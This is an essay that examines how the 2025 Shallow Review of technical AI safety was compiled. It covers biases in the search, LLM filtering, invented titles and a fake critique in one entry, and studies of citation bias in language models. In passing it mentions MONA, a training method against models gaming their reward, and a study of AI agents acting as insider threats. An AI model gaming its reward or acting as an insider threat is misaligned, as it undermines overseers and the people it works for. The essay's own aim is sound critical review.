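The compilers began with arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their papers, often before peer review. They collected every paper from the year to November 2025 with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, including the last term because some academics prefer it to "alignment". Searching for fixed phrases makes reviewers less dependent on memory, so they are as likely to find an unknown student's paper as a friend's if both contain one of the phrases. The search misses interpretability papers that use none of these phrases.

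To catch papers that don't contain their search phrases, the compilers also collected everything by about 120 AI safety researchers, but they don't explain how they chose them. The search can still miss papers by anyone else. Suppose that researchers on the list and researchers off it each wrote 400 relevant papers, and that 40% of each group's papers contain a search phrase. The search would find all 400 papers by the listed researchers and 160 by the others. The listed researchers would then have written 71% of the papers found, but only half of the relevant ones.

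The compilers published their code and the 3,300 links they collected, so someone could test how much the choice of names matters, for example by rerunning the search with 120 interpretability researchers from natural language processing and counting how many new papers belong on the list. If only a handful do, the original choice of names made little difference.

The compilers also collected every post on the Alignment Forum, every LessWrong post about AI, several conference pages, and links gathered by four individuals. This reduces the bias toward formal publication, but it adds a bias toward the interests of two forums with overlapping readers and the tastes of four people.

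A language model then filtered the links for relevance and sorted them into research programs. The compilers noticed that it made "systematic omissions", so they set the filter to keep anything doubtful and checked what remained by hand. That check could remove irrelevant papers but couldn't recover relevant ones the model had rejected. To find those, the compilers would have to read some of the rejects. If the model had rejected 1,500 links and a random sample of 100 contained nothing relevant, they could be 95% confident that it had wrongly rejected no more than about 45 papers.

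People still had to decide what counted as relevant. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), states that "The inclusion criterion is vibes". The 2025 edition defines its scope more carefully, but it gives no test that two people could apply to the same paper and expect to get the same answer.

The compilers' totals are also hard to reconcile. They write in one place that they included about 700 of more than 2,000 links, and in another that they scraped more than 3,000 and published about 800. Links added by hand may explain the extra 100 published, but not the difference in the number found. These totals suggest that the compilers kept between a quarter and a third of what they found. A reader would have to go through the data to tell whether they kept company papers more often than others.

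The compilers also changed the categories. In 2024 many entries were about a particular group or its leader, and the compilers conceded that they had left out research without a manifesto. They describe the 2025 categories as "less charisma-based", with more entries defined by the type of solution, which should help researchers who do good work without promoting it. However, the 2025 edition also opens with a new section on the large companies, which lists 54 papers and posts from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Many of these appear again under a research program. MONA, a Google DeepMind training method meant to stop a model from planning several steps ahead to game its reward, appears in three places. University papers can also appear more than once, but no university has its own section.

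The section on companies is useful because people want to look up what each lab is doing, but it gives company research extra space for a reason unrelated to its quality.

### Who checked the draft

Ten friends in AI safety read the whole draft of about 80 pages. The compilers then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check their own areas.

People who work on a program are best at spotting what a review of it has missed. After Delaney and colleagues published their map of company research, a reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work looked through one of the data files and estimated that about half of that team's papers from the period were missing. A coauthor replied that people had since corrected the labels assigned by a language model, but correcting labels doesn't add missing papers.

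Specialists also have an obvious bias, because they will notice at once if a review omits their own paper but are less likely to notice that a rival's paper or a good critique is missing. Arb Research thanks 34 people by name, and some of them are well represented in the list. Roland Pihlakas, for example, wrote or co-wrote three of the four items under mild optimization, the attempt to build AI systems that settle for a good enough result instead of the maximum. The compilers estimate that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work on this full time, so one might expect a wider range of authors. But Pihlakas may have published more than the others that year, and the acknowledgments don't show whether anyone suggested the papers.

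Five of the 34 are also listed as researchers at Google DeepMind, and none are listed at OpenAI or Anthropic. Consistent with this, Google DeepMind's entry links to a description of how its safety teams are organized, while Anthropic's has question marks in place of two team leaders' names. But Google DeepMind may just publish more about its structure, and the compilers also thank unnamed "others", who could work anywhere.

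The 34 readers included Stephen Casper, who is also among the critics listed under Anthropic. A more deliberate process would assign each entry two readers, one who works on the program and one who doubts it. For about 70 entries, that means about 140 checks, or about three for each of the 50 researchers.

### The critique that did not exist

AE Studio is a company that looks for and tests neglected ideas in AI alignment. After the 2025 list came out, someone from AE Studio commented that all three papers in the company's entry had made-up titles, although the links led to real work with different titles. The entry also listed a nonexistent critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". Its web address contained the words "example-critique", apparently a placeholder from a language model.

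The compilers corrected Shallow Review's entry for *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, which now lists the three titles that the commenter supplied. The entry has no critique and no note of the change.

Another commenter asked how much of the review AI had written. Arb Research replied that it "was written entirely by us" and pointed to the notes on its use of language models. According to those notes, models did one simple task at a time under close supervision, including extracting details from papers and formatting the final text. Either step could have introduced a false title, but a false critique is harder to explain, since there was no article to extract it from. Neither the supervision nor the outside readers caught the errors. None of the 34 people thanked by name is among the researchers listed in AE Studio's entry.

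In one sense open correction worked well, because the person who knew most about the entry could report the error in public and the compilers fixed it. In a printed survey, the invented critique might have remained for years.

But AE Studio had a strong reason to complain because the error misnamed its papers and attacked its work. If a model had instead invented a flattering result or dropped a real critique, AE Studio would have had less reason to mention it, and few other people would have known. Errors that hurt nobody can also go uncorrected. The red-teaming entry still lists the same study of AI agents as insider threats twice. A program could check all 800 titles against the pages they link to in a few minutes, without relying on complaints.

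Comments on the 2024 edition show the same pattern. One researcher pointed out that their work had been listed the year before but was now missing, and the compilers restored it. Another corrected the name, size and aims of their own project. A third reader asked the compilers to delete a critique of research on provably safe AI because it gave no detailed reasons. The compilers kept it and added a footnote recording the objection.

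If reviewers accept every correction, their entries will gradually become more favorable, since most corrections come from people who like the program being reviewed. But reviewers still have to fix real errors. One comment on the 2024 edition repeated a complaint from 2023 that the list had labeled a comment by Nate Soares as a critique when Soares was only summarizing the plan. The mistake was still in the list a year after a reader reported it.

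### Would language models be fairer?

A language model has two advantages over a human reviewer. It has no salary or working relationships at stake, and it doesn't tire when reading 3,300 abstracts. However, it learns what matters from what people have already written, including their citations.

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) covers 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences, with 3,066 references. The researchers hid the works cited in the introductions and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest references without searching. About 36% of GPT-4's suggestions did not exist. Those that did exist had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the references the human authors had chosen.

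The gap was still 1,257 citations when Algaba and colleagues compared GPT-4's real suggestions only with the references those suggestions replaced. Invented references might explain some of the original gap, because GPT-4 tended to invent a reference when the right answer was obscure, and invented references have no citations to count. The gap also remained after the researchers controlled for year, venue, title length and number of authors, and the two newer models showed the same preference.

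Strauss and colleagues found that company papers on generative AI collect far more citations than university papers, so a language model that gives more weight to highly cited papers could favor the frontier labs without anyone intending it. Suppose companies wrote 10% of the papers eligible for a review, and the model gave each of them twice the weight of any other paper. Companies would then get about 18% of the references. A professor who used the model to draft the review would have no competing interest to declare, and counting self-citations would not reveal the skew. Algaba and colleagues did not sort papers by employer, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

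Letting the model search would reduce its reliance on memory, but a search engine may rank famous papers first. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). They kept the titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces. For each piece, the model saw 30 papers chosen at random and could cite at most ten.

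The models tended to cite the same papers. Each model gave between 23% and 30% of its citations to the 12 papers it cited most, compared with about 16% if it had chosen at random. Each paper came up about 30 times, yet every model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited. Models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. Even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration, so consulting several models only partly reduces it.

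The agreement between models from different companies is some reassurance that the models weren't each favoring their own maker's style. But with the authors' names hidden, the models couldn't recognize their makers' papers, so the experiment can't rule out that they would favor those papers in ordinary use.

The experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues doesn't show a general preference for company research. All 120 papers had between 50 and 500 citations, which excludes the most famous work, and the researchers did not compare employers. They leave open whether the models have absorbed researchers' citing habits or have learned what a citable paper sounds like. Either could help the labs if abstracts from well-known labs have set the style. Repeating the experiment with safety papers from companies and universities could show whether the labs benefit.

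A consistent preference is not necessarily a bias, since a good reviewer would also keep choosing the best papers. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the same sets to eight human experts, whose combined choices looked almost exactly like chance. However, one expert completed 41 of the 53, so the result mostly describes one person. The comparison shows that someone reading the same abstracts need not share the models' preferences, but it doesn't show that the models chose badly, because choices that look random aren't a sign of good judgment.

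In pilot runs without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable favoritism. Asking a model to discard only clearly irrelevant papers, as in Arb Research's filter, is therefore probably safer than asking it to name the ten most important.

### Rules from systematic reviews

Systematic reviewers in medicine follow rules meant to reduce the influence of any one person's taste. The table compares the main rules with what the compilers of the 2025 list did.

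| Rule for a systematic review | 2025 list |
| --- | --- |
| Write down the method before starting | Method and categories changed during the work |
| Publish the full search | Search terms, code and candidate links published; the 120 names not explained |
| State what qualifies a study for inclusion | Scope stated, but relevance left to judgment |
| Have two people screen each study independently | Programs divided among the team; no double screening described |
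| Report how many studies were dropped at each stage, and why | Totals conflict, and no reasons given for individual papers |
| Judge the quality of each study | Links to critiques of some programs |

Arb Research calls its list shallow and never claimed to meet these standards. Meeting them would also take a lot of time. If two people each spent a minute on each of the 3,300 links, the screening would take 110 hours in total. The compilers spent roughly 140 hours on the entries, at about two hours each.

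The rule on double screening would probably help the most, because it would show how often two people disagreed about which papers to include. If they disagreed about a third of the papers, readers would know that the list depended heavily on who had compiled it.

Search rules do less to keep bias out of a review's conclusions. The drug reviews that Hansen and colleagues studied were all systematic, and industry ties were still associated with favorable conclusions. A published rule can also be slanted, like the one in a 2026 interpretability review that excluded "outdated works". Systematic methods need a narrow question, so they would suit a review of whether debate makes judges more accurate, but not a review of which research programs deserve the most money.

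### arXiv's rule for surveys

In October 2025 arXiv began requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before submission, according to its announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025). 404 Media reported that authors must include proof, and that arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

arXiv explained that generative AI had made such papers "fast and easy to write". It presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules, but it has practical consequences. Moderators had previously accepted surveys at their own discretion, as HKUST Library told its university's researchers.

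The requirement should keep out many surveys that even their authors haven't read closely. But a letter of acceptance only shows that some referees approved. arXiv's moderators don't repeat the search, count the self-citations or check whether the survey describes rival programs fairly, and the referees may not have done so either. A journal will usually send a survey of interpretability to interpretability researchers, who are unlikely to object that it gives their field too much space. Judging by the trial by John and colleagues, showing referees the authors' competing interests probably wouldn't change much.

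Peer review also takes time, so under the new rule Ji and colleagues would have had to hold back their 2023 preprint until a journal accepted it, or post it elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford researchers to post such papers there, and a frontier lab can publish on its own website, which already has many readers. Independent researchers will find it harder to get noticed, especially by reviewers who, like Arb Research's compilers, start their search on arXiv.
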